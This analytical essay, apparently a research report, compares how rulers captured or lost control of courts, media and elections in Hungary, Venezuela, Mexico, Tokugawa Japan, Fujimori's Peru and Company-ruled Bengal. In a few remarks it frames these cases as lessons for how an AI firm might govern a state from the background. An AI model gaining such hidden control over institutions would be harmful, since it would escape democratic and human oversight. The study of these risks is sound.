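By the end of Orbán's rule, his loyalists controlled about 80 percent of Hungary's media outlets. The state helped pay for this control by advertising in friendly outlets, many of which belonged to a single foundation, KESMA. Newspapers that criticised the government could still publish, but they had to compete with rivals that received state advertising money. Public television did not interview the main opposition candidate during the 2026 campaign, and a pro-Orbán company owned the billboards.

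Fidesz took over the courts mostly through appointments. In 2011 it cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka. It also restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws, then filled that court with judges serving twelve-year terms. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025, and Scheppele says he never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. Polt then became president of the Constitutional Court.

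But Fidesz still let candidates campaign freely and let officials prepare the election professionally. International observers from ODIHR reported both in their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), though they also found "no level playing field". The government harassed its main challenger, Péter Magyar. Intelligence officers tried to infiltrate his party, and prosecutors wanted to charge him with throwing someone's phone into the Danube after a row in a bar. But the European Parliament, of which he was a member, refused to lift his immunity, and he stayed on the ballot.

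### How the seat bonus changed sides

Magyar had spent twenty years in Fidesz and knew how its system worked. He spent most of two years campaigning in the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day, whereas earlier opposition leaders had rarely campaigned outside the big cities. He ran as a centre-right patriot so that Fidesz voters could switch without moving left.

The rallies also showed people who wanted Orbán gone that many others agreed, which they had no other way to learn. Ésik describes villages where people kept their faces blank and never discussed politics with strangers, so they couldn't tell how many neighbours shared their view. Once the crowds became visible, voting against him felt less risky, which brought out more people. Fidesz's operation for getting voters to the polls still worked, in Ésik's view, but newcomers outnumbered the people it could reach.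 Turnout rose from about 70 percent in 2022 to 79.56 percent.

Reports of the result differ because many appeared before officials had finished counting. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), published the day after the election, gave Magyar's party, Tisza, 138 seats. Scheppele expected Tisza to lose a seat or two when the remaining votes were counted, since Hungarians in neighbouring countries had reliably supported Orbán. Instead, The Star's *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reported that postal votes, embassy votes and votes cast away from home had raised the total to 141.

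The table compares those results with the seats each party would have won if all 199 had been divided in proportion to the list votes of the three parties that entered parliament. The vote shares come from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026).

| Party | List vote | Proportional seats | Early count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.18% | 109 | 138 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally | 38.61% | 79 | 55 | 52 |
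| Our Homeland (far right) | 5.63% | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Tisza would have had a majority either way, but changing the constitution takes 133 seats. A proportional system would have left it 24 short.

Tisza's whole bonus came from the districts. D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026) shows that Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts, or 91 percent, with little more than half the vote. It won 45 list seats, fewer than the 51 that its list votes alone would have earned, because a party's list also gets credit for votes cast for its defeated district candidates, and Fidesz now had many defeated candidates.

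Another Fidesz rule softened that loss. If a candidate wins a district by 30,000 votes to 20,000, the loser's party adds 20,000 votes to its list total. Since 2011, the winner's party has also added the 9,999 votes its candidate didn't need to win. This gives the largest party extra list votes on top of the district seats it wins.

Fidesz kept electoral rules that over-reward the first-place party, even though they could also help an opponent. *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen 2026) explains that Orbán expected to face several opposition parties indefinitely, with Fidesz always the largest single bloc. The rules looked safe for Fidesz after 2022, when the opposition united and Fidesz still won 88 districts. In 2026, independent pollsters forecast a Tisza victory for months, and the ruling camp ridiculed them. Such rules protect a ruler only if he knows which party will come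 first, and that is hard to find out when he has frightened people out of talking about politics.

### The officials Orbán left behind

Orbán's appointees stayed in office after he lost the election. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) listed officials whose terms outlasted the new parliament's and who could block much of what it did. The most dangerous was the Fiscal Council, a three-member body whose consent parliament needed for any budget. If two members refused and parliament had not passed a budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve parliament and call an election. All three members and the president owed their jobs to Orbán's party, Fidesz.

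Magyar asked the president, the chief prosecutor and several others to resign, and they refused. Scheppele predicted that the president and the Constitutional Court would almost surely stall the most important reforms. She had good reason to expect this after what happened in Poland. Donald Tusk's coalition defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023, but a president from that party's camp and a tribunal full of its appointees have blocked much of what Tusk promised.

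In Hungary, the new government removed the obstacles within about three months of taking office. In mid-July, Tisza used its two-thirds majority to pass a constitutional amendment ending President Tamás Sulyok's term. He signed it on the last day of his five-day deadline, according to ABC News' *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026). The Constitutional Court could not easily have saved him, because in 2013 Fidesz had barred it from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments, at a time when only Fidesz could pass them.

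| Office | Orbán-era term due to end | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2029 | Parliament ended Sulyok's term in July and later chose András Baka |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 | Polt and three other judges lost their seats to a restored age limit of 70 |
| Chief prosecutor | After 2030 | Gábor Bálint Nagy resigned in July |
| Head of the media authority | 2030 | The new government removed him |
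| Fiscal Council | 2029, 2031 and 2034 | The council lost its veto over the budget |

OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes many other changes the government made. The government suspended the public broadcaster's news for several days and ran an apology for years of propaganda instead. It reduced the number of subjects on which laws need a two-thirds majority, restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, and announced an end to state advertising in KESMA's outlets. It also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had used to investigate his critics.

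Some of this took longer. The age limit did not remove the other eleven constitutional judges, and the court did not elect a new president, Pál Sonnevend, until 2 November. The governing party rejected Baka's first nominee for chief prosecutor before accepting his second, Péter Fejes, that same week, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's governing party backs nominee for chief prosecutor* (2026). In early December, prosecutors' offices were still removing Orbán-era appointees, including the son of a former speaker of parliament, from senior posts, Pester Lloyd's *Söhne von Kövér und Kontrát abgesetzt* (2026) reported.

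The seat bonus in Orbán's own electoral system let Tisza remove his appointees after voters removed him. Under a proportional system, Tisza would have won 109 seats, enough to govern but not to remove the president, and Hungary would probably look more like Poland.

It is less clear whether this is good for Hungarian democracy. Orbán responded to Sulyok's removal by writing that "tyranny is no longer a threat, but a reality". He is not neutral, but others share a milder version of the worry. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the 2022 and 2026 results are nearly identical with the party names swapped, and that Magyar has used the supermajority powers Fidesz relied on against Fidesz itself. Electing a chief prosecutor takes two-thirds of parliament, a safeguard meant to force parties to compromise, but a party with 71 percent of the seats can do it alone.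 On the other hand, Tisza has limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which disqualifies Orbán but will also bind Magyar.

Scheppele cites research on democracies that slid toward autocracy and then recovered. Over the past thirty years, 90 percent of them suffered another autocratic episode within five years.

Orbán's informal power faded quickly, which may be the most relevant part of the story for a company that governs from the background. Within weeks, a leading private television channel had fired its news director, an allied tycoon had offered to give his media holdings to the state, and security service employees were writing to Magyar's team to pledge loyalty. These people had obeyed Orbán largely because he controlled the state's money and police, and he lost both when he lost office. But a firm that owned what the government depended on would still own it after an election.

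### Venezuela's tally sheets

Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, faced a worse defeat in the election of 28 July 2024 but stayed in office. His government had already barred the most popular opposition leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so Edmundo González, a little-known retired diplomat, ran in her place.

Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Machado's movement organised volunteers to collect them. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner and later gave the result as about 52 percent to 43, but it never published figures for individual polling stations. The opposition scanned the sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines and put them online. Those sheets showed González winning by about 67 percent to 30.

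The Carter Center, which had observers in the country, concluded that the election did not meet international standards. A panel of United Nations experts found that a sample of the published sheets carried the security features of genuine ones. If the sheets are right, the official result cut González's share by 24 points, more than twice the scale of the fraud in Serbia in 2000 or Ukraine in 2004.

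None of this removed Maduro from power. The supreme court certified his victory in August, security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain in September after a judge ordered his arrest. Maduro began a new term in January 2025. The condition for obedience was not met because nobody inside Venezuela could punish the breach, even though almost everyone noticed it.

By Levitsky and Way's criteria, this Venezuelan election was a façade, since the government excluded a major candidate and announced a result with no visible relation to the votes. Yet Maduro's officials must have been worried the night before. This suggests that the eve-of-election test should also cover whether incumbents think losing the vote would mean losing power.

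Maduro lost power only when American forces seized him in January 2026. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. In July she said that Venezuela would vote when it was ready. In late October, with Machado back in the country and pressing for a date, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but did not set a date (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*). She argued that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could lead the transition (MercoPress, 2026, *I am the right person*).

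Some Venezuelans now describe their country as under a *gobierno tutelado*, or supervised government. *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado* (Espinoza, 2026) used the phrase in September. If the description is accurate, Venezuela has moved from a hegemonic regime to something like a tutelary one, supervised by a foreign government instead of generals. No one has yet taken office as a result of the 2024 vote.

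### Why one ruler left and the other stayed

The size of the defeat can't explain why Fidesz gave up power after its loss and Maduro did not. Tisza beat Fidesz by 15 points, while the tally sheets put González ahead of Maduro by 37.

The armed forces are a more promising explanation. Venezuelan officers ran ministries, state companies and much of the trade in food, which gave many of them as much to lose as Maduro. The defence minister of ten years publicly backed the declared result. Orbán also had a force of his own, an anti-terrorism police unit once led by his former bodyguard. But discipline in his security services had begun to break down before the vote. A police captain described on camera how domestic intelligence had tried to recruit moles inside Tisza, and an army captain gave interviews about a military adventure that Orbán's son had proposed in Chad. To overturn the election,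 Orbán would have needed many people like them to keep quiet and follow orders.

Stealing the vote would also have been harder for Orbán than for Maduro. Fidesz had tilted almost everything that happened before election day, but it hadn't built a system for inventing results afterwards. Maduro had an electoral council willing to announce a winner without showing its figures.

Foreign ties gave Orbán more reason than Maduro to leave office. For years, membership in the European Union had strengthened Orbán's position. Kelemen points out that Hungary received more EU money per person than any other member, and that Orbán used it to reward his supporters while Germany's Christian Democrats shielded him from sanctions. The EU began suspending funds only at the end of 2022. Growth stalled, the rewards shrank, and voters who had tolerated corruption while their living standards rose stopped tolerating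 it. By the time of the election, refusing to leave would have put the rest of the money and Hungary's place in the EU at risk. Venezuela had been under heavy American sanctions since 2019, so Maduro had already faced much of what foreign governments could threaten him with. He also had support from Russia, China and Cuba.

This partly supports Levitsky and Way's theory about ties with the West, which Hungary had seemed to contradict. The ties mattered in the end, but they first financed the regime for more than a decade.

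Maduro also risked more than Orbán by leaving office. American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020 and offered a $15 million reward for information leading to his arrest, and the International Criminal Court was investigating his government. He could reasonably expect to go to prison if he lost power. Orbán had lost elections in 2002 and 2006 and returned to power in 2010. He stayed on as leader of Fidesz, and some of his closest allies moved to the European Parliament, where members have immunity.

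He may have underestimated the consequences of accepting defeat. By November, two of his former ministers and a former central bank governor were under arrest, and the new term limit barred him from ever being prime minister again. Voters may well want this, and the charges may be justified. But a ruler elsewhere who is deciding whether to accept defeat will have noticed these consequences.

All of these differences favour the same outcome, so we can't tell from two countries which mattered most. But the comparison suggests that whether an election can remove a ruler depends heavily on things outside the election.

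### How Mexico's elections came to matter

Hungary's elections were unfair but still real contests, so they do not show whether an institution that is only a façade can recover. Mexico's elections were a façade and later recovered. In 1976 José López Portillo won the presidency as the only registered candidate, and the ruling party, the PRI, ran the elections through the interior ministry it controlled.

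The PRI was embarrassed by an election with only one candidate. In 1977 it legalised more opposition parties, including the Communists, and reserved 100 of the 400 seats in the lower house for smaller parties. This gave opponents a reason to compete for seats instead of taking up arms, and the PRI gave up little power because it could still win the other 300 seats.

The concession became riskier for the PRI after the debt crisis of 1982. In *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007), Kenneth Greene argues that the party had won for decades because it could spend the state's resources on its campaigns. Mexico had more than 1,100 state-owned companies in 1982 and just over 200 a decade later. As the government sold them, the PRI had fewer jobs and contracts to hand out, and opposition parties found it easier to recruit.

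In 1988 Mexico's PRI nearly lost the presidency. Officials stopped releasing results on election night, blamed the computer system, and eventually declared Carlos Salinas the winner with just over half the vote, a result few of his opponents believed. But the PRI had fallen below two-thirds of the lower house, so for the first time it needed another party's votes to amend the constitution. The conservative National Action Party supplied them and wanted electoral reform, among other things, in return.

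That rule had been in the constitution all along, but it constrained nobody while the PRI held nearly every seat. It became a constraint once the party's share of seats fell. Similarly, Hungary's two-thirds rule protected Fidesz's appointees until Fidesz's opponents held two-thirds of the seats.

Mexico created a separate electoral institute in 1990, although the interior minister still chaired its council. A 1996 reform removed him and gave parties far more public money, which narrowed the enormous spending gap of the 1994 campaign. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and lost the presidency to Vicente Fox of National Action in 2000. The outgoing president, Ernesto Zedillo, recognised the result on television on election night.

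Mexico's recovery took 23 years from the first reform, and the ruling party made most of the changes itself. At each stage it gave up a little control because its opponents could otherwise protest, boycott or withhold votes it needed. Pepinsky would say, with some justification, that the institutions changed because the economy had already shifted power. But when the ruling party weakened, Mexico already had a fixed calendar of elections, a ban on presidents serving twice and a legislature where the opposition could win seats, and these gave the opposition something specific to demand.

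### How the emperor's authority returned in Japan

Japan's emperor had fewer means of removing a ruler. The Tokugawa family governed as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603. The emperor legally appointed the shogun, but the shogun controlled the emperor's income and movements, and regulations issued in 1615 required the emperor to devote himself to scholarship. The court in Kyoto was a façade for some 250 years, which is why an AI executive who might govern behind an elected government has been compared to a shogun.

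The shogun's own officials began to change this. After the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, the government faced an unpopular treaty and wanted someone to share the blame. In 1858 it sent a senior official to Kyoto to ask for the emperor's approval, expecting a formality, but the court refused. When the shogun's chief minister signed the treaty anyway, opponents could accuse the government of defying the emperor, which had been hard to do when nobody consulted him.

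A ruler who seeks a hollow institution's approval so that a difficult decision looks legitimate takes a risk, because asking implies that the institution's answer matters.

The emperor still had no army. The troops who fought the shogun came from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains in the south-west whose leaders had their own reasons for wanting the Tokugawa gone. They had bought modern rifles, and Chōshū had beaten back an invasion by the shogun's forces in 1866. In November 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, formally returned his governing authority to the emperor. His family still had the largest lands and army, and he probably hoped to placate his critics and keep most of his power as the greatest lord in a new council.

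His opponents didn't let him. On 3 January 1868 they seized the palace gates in Kyoto and proclaimed, in the name of the fifteen-year-old Emperor Meiji, that the emperor ruled again. Yoshinobu's army marched on the city later that month and lost at Toba and Fushimi, although it had roughly 15,000 men against about 5,000. During the fighting, the Satsuma and Chōshū side raised an imperial banner, which made the shogun's soldiers rebels against the throne. One ally refused to let his retreating troops into its castle, and another changed sides and fired on them. Yoshinobu fled by ship and soon stopped resisting, although some of his supporters fought on until 1869.

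Better weapons and leadership might have won the battle without the emperor's authority. But many lords were waiting to see who would win, and the banner gave them a reason and an excuse to abandon the larger army. Formal authority worked here as a signal that helped people who already had weapons act together.

The emperor's hollow office had helped to remove one dominant actor, but it did not restrain the next in the same way. Men from Satsuma and Chōshū governed Japan for decades in the emperor's name, and the emperor mostly approved what they decided.

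### Do elections endanger autocrats on average?

Hungary and Venezuela point in opposite directions, so it helps to know what usually happens. In *Autocratic Elections*, Carl Henrik Knutsen, Håvard Mokleiv Nygård and Tore Wig (2017) studied 259 autocracies between 1946 and 2008. They suspected that earlier researchers had disagreed because some were asking about the effect of holding an election in a given year, and others about the effect of being a regime that holds elections.

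Knutsen, Nygård and Wig found that holding an election made a regime more likely to collapse in the short term. An election gives opponents a date to organise around, and a stolen result gives everyone the same grievance at once. They also found some evidence, which they describe as weaker, that elections made regimes more stable over the medium to long term, perhaps because elections help rulers win over rivals and find out where their enemies are.

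The problem with such comparisons is that rulers can avoid elections they expect to lose. Elections will look safer for rulers than they are if only confident rulers hold them, and more dangerous if rulers in trouble hold them to calm a crisis. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig still found the short-term effect after adjusting for this, although no statistical adjustment can fully capture what a ruler was thinking.

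Jason Brownlee's earlier *Portents of Pluralism* (2009), which studied 158 regimes from 1975 to 2004, found instead that regimes with competitive elections were not especially likely to lose power. When they did fall, democracy was more likely to follow than after the fall of other autocracies.

The two studies agree about the long term. Brownlee compared types of regime over many years and found no lasting increase in danger, and Knutsen, Nygård and Wig found none either. They differ about the short term, where the later study's finding deserves more weight because it covers more regimes and a longer period, and separates the election itself from the years around it. But that study counts any collapse, including coups and uprisings, so it doesn't show that the regimes fell because voters chose someone else.

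Michael Bernhard, Amanda Edgell and Staffan Lindberg (2020) studied how the danger to a ruler changes with experience. *Institutionalising Electoral Uncertainty and Authoritarian Regime Survival* covers 262 authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010 and separates those that became democracies from those that collapsed in other ways. In regimes with real competition, the first three multiparty elections substantially raised the chance of democracy, and after that the danger declined. Few regimes stayed competitive for that long, and most of the others had fallen or found ways to make election results certain.

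Orbán lost the fourth election he held after returning to power in 2010, although by this account his greatest risk of losing should already have passed.

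## Which checks did Peru's intelligence chief pay most to control?

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, an adviser to Peru's President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, members of Congress and television owners, and kept receipts for the payments. Those receipts are more direct evidence of which institution a ruler fears most than counts of elections and collapses, which mainly show how often rulers fall.

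### How Montesinos ran Peru

Montesinos was an army officer until the army discharged him on charges of selling secret documents to the United States. He then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Fujimori was a political novice when he won the presidency in 1990, with no real party and few friends in the military. Montesinos had the connections Fujimori lacked, and took charge of the national intelligence service, SIN. Within a year, retired generals were warning American intelligence officers that SIN was "in effect running the state".

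In April 1992 Fujimori closed Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed large numbers of judges and prosecutors, and the army sent tanks through the streets. Most Peruvians supported him, but they also wanted elections and a legislature. The United States put its aid in doubt, and the Organization of American States threatened sanctions. Catherine Conaghan's *The Permanent Coup* (2005) describes how Fujimori gave in and restored the institutions, then looked for ways to stop his opponents from using them. After he won a second term in 1995, his party's majority in Congress took instructions from Montesinos and removed the legal obstacles to a third.

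Montesinos controlled these institutions through separate deals with the people in them, and more than 1,600 Peruvians later faced criminal charges over their part in his network. No court would enforce a bribery contract, so he usually paid by the month, which gave each recipient a reason to cooperate until the next payment. He also filmed his meetings. The tapes helped him keep track of who had promised what and proved that the other person was guilty too. They could also have brought down President Fujimori, who therefore could not safely fire him.

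Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month under one contract, which McMillan and Zoido translated in an early draft of their study of the bribes. The channel's owners agreed to let Montesinos ("the Contractor" in the document) review every news programme before it aired, and to show nothing political without his written approval. The contract expired on 9 April 2000, the day of the first round of the presidential election.

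### What each check cost

In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists McMillan and Zoido used Montesinos's records to list the prices of his bribes from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was a third term for Fujimori. They had transcripts of 66 of his meetings, signed contracts, and bribe receipts that a Peruvian journalist gave them. They also used reports from congressional investigations, testimony from subordinates seeking shorter sentences, and their own interviews with former officials and prosecutors. Because insiders had reasons to lie, they looked for more than one source wherever they could.

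| Check | Typical monthly price | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Members of Congress | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $1.5 million for the largest, about $500,000 each for two others | Over $3 million |

Peru's intelligence chief typically paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician. He paid Channel 4, which had the most viewers, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. Newspapers received more than politicians but far less than television channels. One tabloid earned roughly $60,000 a month under a deal that paid $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline.

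The figures for judges are the weakest. McMillan and Zoido had receipts for only some of them, guessed that the payments were monthly, and assumed the rest. Their early draft used other figures, which put a Supreme Court judge at about $25,000 a month, so it isn't clear that judges were cheaper than politicians. The television figures are also uncertain, but they are probably too low. Calderón Bentin (2018), in *The Politics of Illusion*, puts the payments to Channel 4 at $22.7 million between 1999 and 2000, well above the $9 million in its main contract. Neither correction would change which check cost the most.

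McMillan and Zoido write that Fujimori and Montesinos kept up a "facade of democracy", but their draft classed the regime as competitive authoritarian. The size of the bribes fits that label better, because Montesinos would have had little reason to pay $1.5 million a month to silence an institution that had no force. Channel 4's news was a façade only as long as he kept making the monthly payments.

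### What a bribe reveals

The method relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices are evidence of what things are worth to them. Montesinos paid $1.5 million a month to control Channel 4, so he must have expected free reporting there to do him at least that much damage.

Montesinos might have been willing to pay more than he did. If a congressman would sell his vote for $10,000, Montesinos had no reason to offer more, even if losing that vote would have cost him millions. The high prices he paid for television are good evidence that he feared it, but he may have feared Congress too, even though he paid less for it.

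### Why television cost so much

One reason McMillan and Zoido give for television's high price is that each channel could hold out on its own. Individual politicians and judges had less bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties, so no single defector could threaten the majority. He paid five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He needed only these 17 of the 69 opposition members, and if one asked for too much, he could try another. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges, and in the lower courts he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge.

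Montesinos needed to control every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could tell the whole country what the others were hiding. Besley and Prat (2006) model this argument formally in *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand?*. If only one outlet reports a story, it gets the entire audience for it, so a government that wants silence must pay each outlet roughly what it could earn as the only one reporting the truth.

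Suppose, using invented numbers, that controlling Congress and controlling television are each worth 100 to a ruler, and that any congressman or channel owner would sell for as little as 1. The ruler needs ten of 69 congressmen. He can replace anyone who demands 5, so the price stays near 1 and Congress costs him about 10. But he needs all three channels, so any owner can block the deal by refusing to sell. Suppose each owner therefore gets the minimum of 1 plus an equal share of the remaining 97, which is split among the three owners and the ruler. Each owner then gets about 25, and television costs about 76 in total. That is more than seven times the cost of Congress, although the two are worth the same to him.

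So bargaining power could explain much of the gap in Peru even if television had been no more dangerous than Congress. McMillan and Zoido's second reason is that television was more dangerous. In their view, the final check on a government is a large number of citizens acting together, and a citizen who knows about a crime may still stay at home if she isn't sure that others know. When television broadcasts the crime, everyone learns about it and knows that everyone else has too. In the earlier condition for obedience, this raises p, the chance that people notice a breach, and can also raise q, the chance that they act.

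They write V(M, J) for what control is worth to Montesinos. M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judiciary. Their claim is that

**V(1,1) > V(1,0) > 0, and V(0,1) = 0**

A ruler gains something by controlling the media alone, and more by also controlling the courts. But he gains nothing from controlling the courts while the media are free, because judges can't protect him from a public that has seen what he did.

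The checks still depended on one another. For example, a compliant judge helped Montesinos take over a television channel, and with television under his control, an honest judge had few places to expose a corrupt colleague.

Evidence other than prices also points to television's importance. Montesinos said he met the channel owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. He told one of them that he monitored news broadcasts around the clock and added up the favourable and unfavourable coverage. One of his generals told a meeting in 1999, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." Montesinos was much less worried about newspapers. He dismissed *El Comercio*, a respected daily that criticised the government, because it printed only 80,000 copies.

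### The tape on Channel N

*El Comercio* also owned Channel N, a cable news station with a few tens of thousands of subscribers. It was the only private television news outlet that Montesinos had not bought. He may have thought it too small to matter, or its owners may have valued their reputation too much to sell.

On 14 September 2000 two opposition congressmen, Luis Iberico and Fernando Olivera, showed reporters a tape taken from Montesinos's office by his bookkeeper. In it Montesinos counts out $15,000 for Alberto Kouri, a congressman who had switched to Fujimori's party. Kouri later said on television that the money was a loan. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and threatened to bring them down with him if he fell. But Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The other channels soon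 broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people had already seen or heard about it.

Weeks earlier, 53 percent of Peruvians had approved of Fujimori, according to Calderón Bentin. Within 48 hours of the broadcast, he fired Montesinos, promised to dismantle SIN and called new elections in which he would not run. He resigned by fax from Tokyo on 19 November, but Congress refused to accept the resignation and removed him for moral incapacity. Montesinos had bought a majority there for less than $300,000 a month, but when the payments stopped, Congress still had the legal power to dismiss a president. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, a 2019 article, argues more generally that the regime's electoral and institutional rules contributed to its end.

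A court later convicted Montesinos of "usurpation of authority", among other crimes. He had expected to leave prison in 2026, and some supporters were already promoting him as an adviser to the current president, Fujimori's daughter Keiko. Judges ruled in November that his murder sentences must be added together, which keeps him in prison for another eleven years (Romero Calle, 2026, *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037*).

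The speed of the collapse supports the claim that a single free channel could undo everything Montesinos had bought. But independent newspapers had reported corruption for years without bringing the government down. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Kuchma telling officials to harass his opponents and manipulate an election. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori was already weaker, because the economy had slowed and an election that many considered rigged had brought protesters into the streets. Peruvians could also see the bribe for themselves, while the Ukrainian recordings were only audio and reached the public mainly as transcripts on the internet.

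### What the prices leave out

The size of a bribe also depends on how rich the recipient is. A judge might find it hard to refuse two or three times his salary, but a few thousand dollars a month would mean little to the owner of a television channel. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap, because the channels were deep in debt and their owners needed money. The owners might have charged even more if they had been more financially secure.

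Threats can also make bribes smaller. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both bribes and punishment to influence officials, and an official who fears punishment will accept a smaller bribe. Peru's judges had good reason to be afraid. Fujimori had purged the courts in 1992, and by 1997, 73 percent of judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. The bribes of 1998 to 2000 therefore measure the cost of controlling courts he had already weakened. Controlling the courts of 1991 might have cost far more, including the sanctions and loss of aid that Fujimori risked with his coup.

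Channel 2's price has the same problem, because Montesinos paid it only after taking the channel from an owner who wouldn't sell. The majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, said that he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. In 1997 the channel reported that SIN had tortured its own agents and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The interior ministry then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law barred foreigners from owning a channel. A judge gave control to minority shareholders, who later took $500,000 a month. The takeover also provoked protests in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

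Force may be especially likely where bribes fail. *Plata y Plomo*, a study of Italian local government, found that raising municipal officials' pay led to more criminal attacks on them, probably because better-paid officials were less willing to do criminals favours. A list of bribes paid would leave out officials whom nobody had managed to bribe.

Channel N doesn't have a price either, even though it was the first to broadcast the tape that ended the regime. Ranking Peru's checks only by what Montesinos spent would put it last. A missing price can mean that a check is harmless or that nobody could buy it, and Montesinos may have confused the two.

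To use the method elsewhere, researchers would need to know what one ruler paid several institutions over the same period and what each promised in return. They would also need to know which offers people refused, since a refusal shows that the real price was higher than the offer. Finally, they would need a record of threats and dismissals, and some evidence of why the ruler left certain bodies alone.

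The government also influenced the media by means other than cash payments. The Peruvian state became the country's largest advertiser, and its spending on advertising rose by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999, much of it to reward friendly media. The owner of Channel 13 took no recorded cash, but he got help with his business and his court cases in return for removing a popular presenter who criticised the government.

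Few rulers keep records this full, and those that exist usually become public only after the regime has fallen. Even Peru's are incomplete, since many people believe Fujimori took several hundred tapes with him when he fled. Legal spending, such as an AI firm's lobbying, is easier to trace, but disclosure forms don't list the offers officials turned down or the threats that made an offer unnecessary.

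## Can a business rule a state without holding its offices?

Montesinos bought judges and broadcasters for a president, using the state's money and his position in its intelligence service. Some businesses and their owners have run governments for themselves. The English East India Company governed Bengal from 1765 to 1772 while a local ruler kept his title. The businessman Vladimir Plahotniuc dominated Moldova from about 2016 to 2019. The billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili stepped down as prime minister of Georgia in 2013, but many Georgians think he has run the country since.

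These are cases, or alleged cases, of informal rule, meaning steady control over state decisions by someone with no legal authority to make them. To compare them, we need to know what the business or its owner controlled, how orders reached officials, what the formal bodies could still refuse, and whether and how the arrangement ended.

### How the East India Company governed Bengal

Bengal was formally a province of the Mughal Empire, but by the eighteenth century its governor, the nawab, ruled it almost independently. The East India Company had come there to trade. Its army defeated one nawab at Plassey in 1757 and helped to install another. By 1765 nobody could become nawab without the Company's consent.

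The Mughals traditionally divided the government of a province between two officials. The diwan collected taxes and judged civil cases, while the nazim commanded the troops and judged criminal cases. In August 1765 Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, got the emperor, Shah Alam II, to make the Company diwan. The young Nawab, Najm-ud-Daula, remained responsible for order and criminal justice.

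But he had no army, and as the history *British India* points out, he could get the money for one only from the Company. Under the new terms, the Company paid him about 5.3 million rupees a year and the emperor 2.6 million. Clive expected the Company to keep at least 12.2 million after expenses, according to letters from the family's papers published in Malcolm's *The Life of Robert, Lord Clive* (1836).

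Clive had planned this before he met the emperor. In July he told his colleagues that the Company would be secure only if it always had the power "to overawe the very Nabob we are bound by treaty to support". He also reported that the Nawab was delighted with his allowance and said, "Thank God! I shall now have as many dancing girls as I please." Clive may have embellished the quotation, because he wanted to show that the Nawab was unfit to govern.

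The Company sent most of its orders through Muhammad Reza Khan, who was both its deputy for revenue and the Nawab's deputy, so he could act for either half of the government. When the Nawab's officers stopped some Dutch boats, the head of the Dutch trading post asked Clive to free them, although Clive had no formal authority over those officers. Clive replied that he had spoken to Reza Khan, who would that day order the release of any boat whose cargo matched its permit.

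The Company could have deposed the Nawab, but it had reasons to keep him. French, Dutch and Danish companies also traded in Bengal, and their governments might have objected to open British rule. In 1766 Clive argued that the Company should not take any more revenue from the province if it wanted to "avoid giving umbrage to the European powers" and "keep up the appearance of the present form of government". The emperor's grant also helped protect the Company from its own government, because British law officers had advised in 1757 that conquered land belonged to the Crown. And the Company had few employees who understood Bengal's taxes, so it needed the existing officials to collect them.

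Clive's letter suggests that the need to keep up appearances restrained the Company a little, since heavier taxes would have revealed that it was in charge. But this restraint depended on the Company's governor continuing to care about appearances.

The emperor could bargain before he signed, though with little success. He asked for 3.2 million rupees in arrears and for troops to put him back on his throne in Delhi, and Clive refused both. Once the emperor had signed, he could not take the grant back. In 1771 he left for Delhi under the protection of the Marathas, a rival power, and the Company stopped paying him but kept collecting the taxes.

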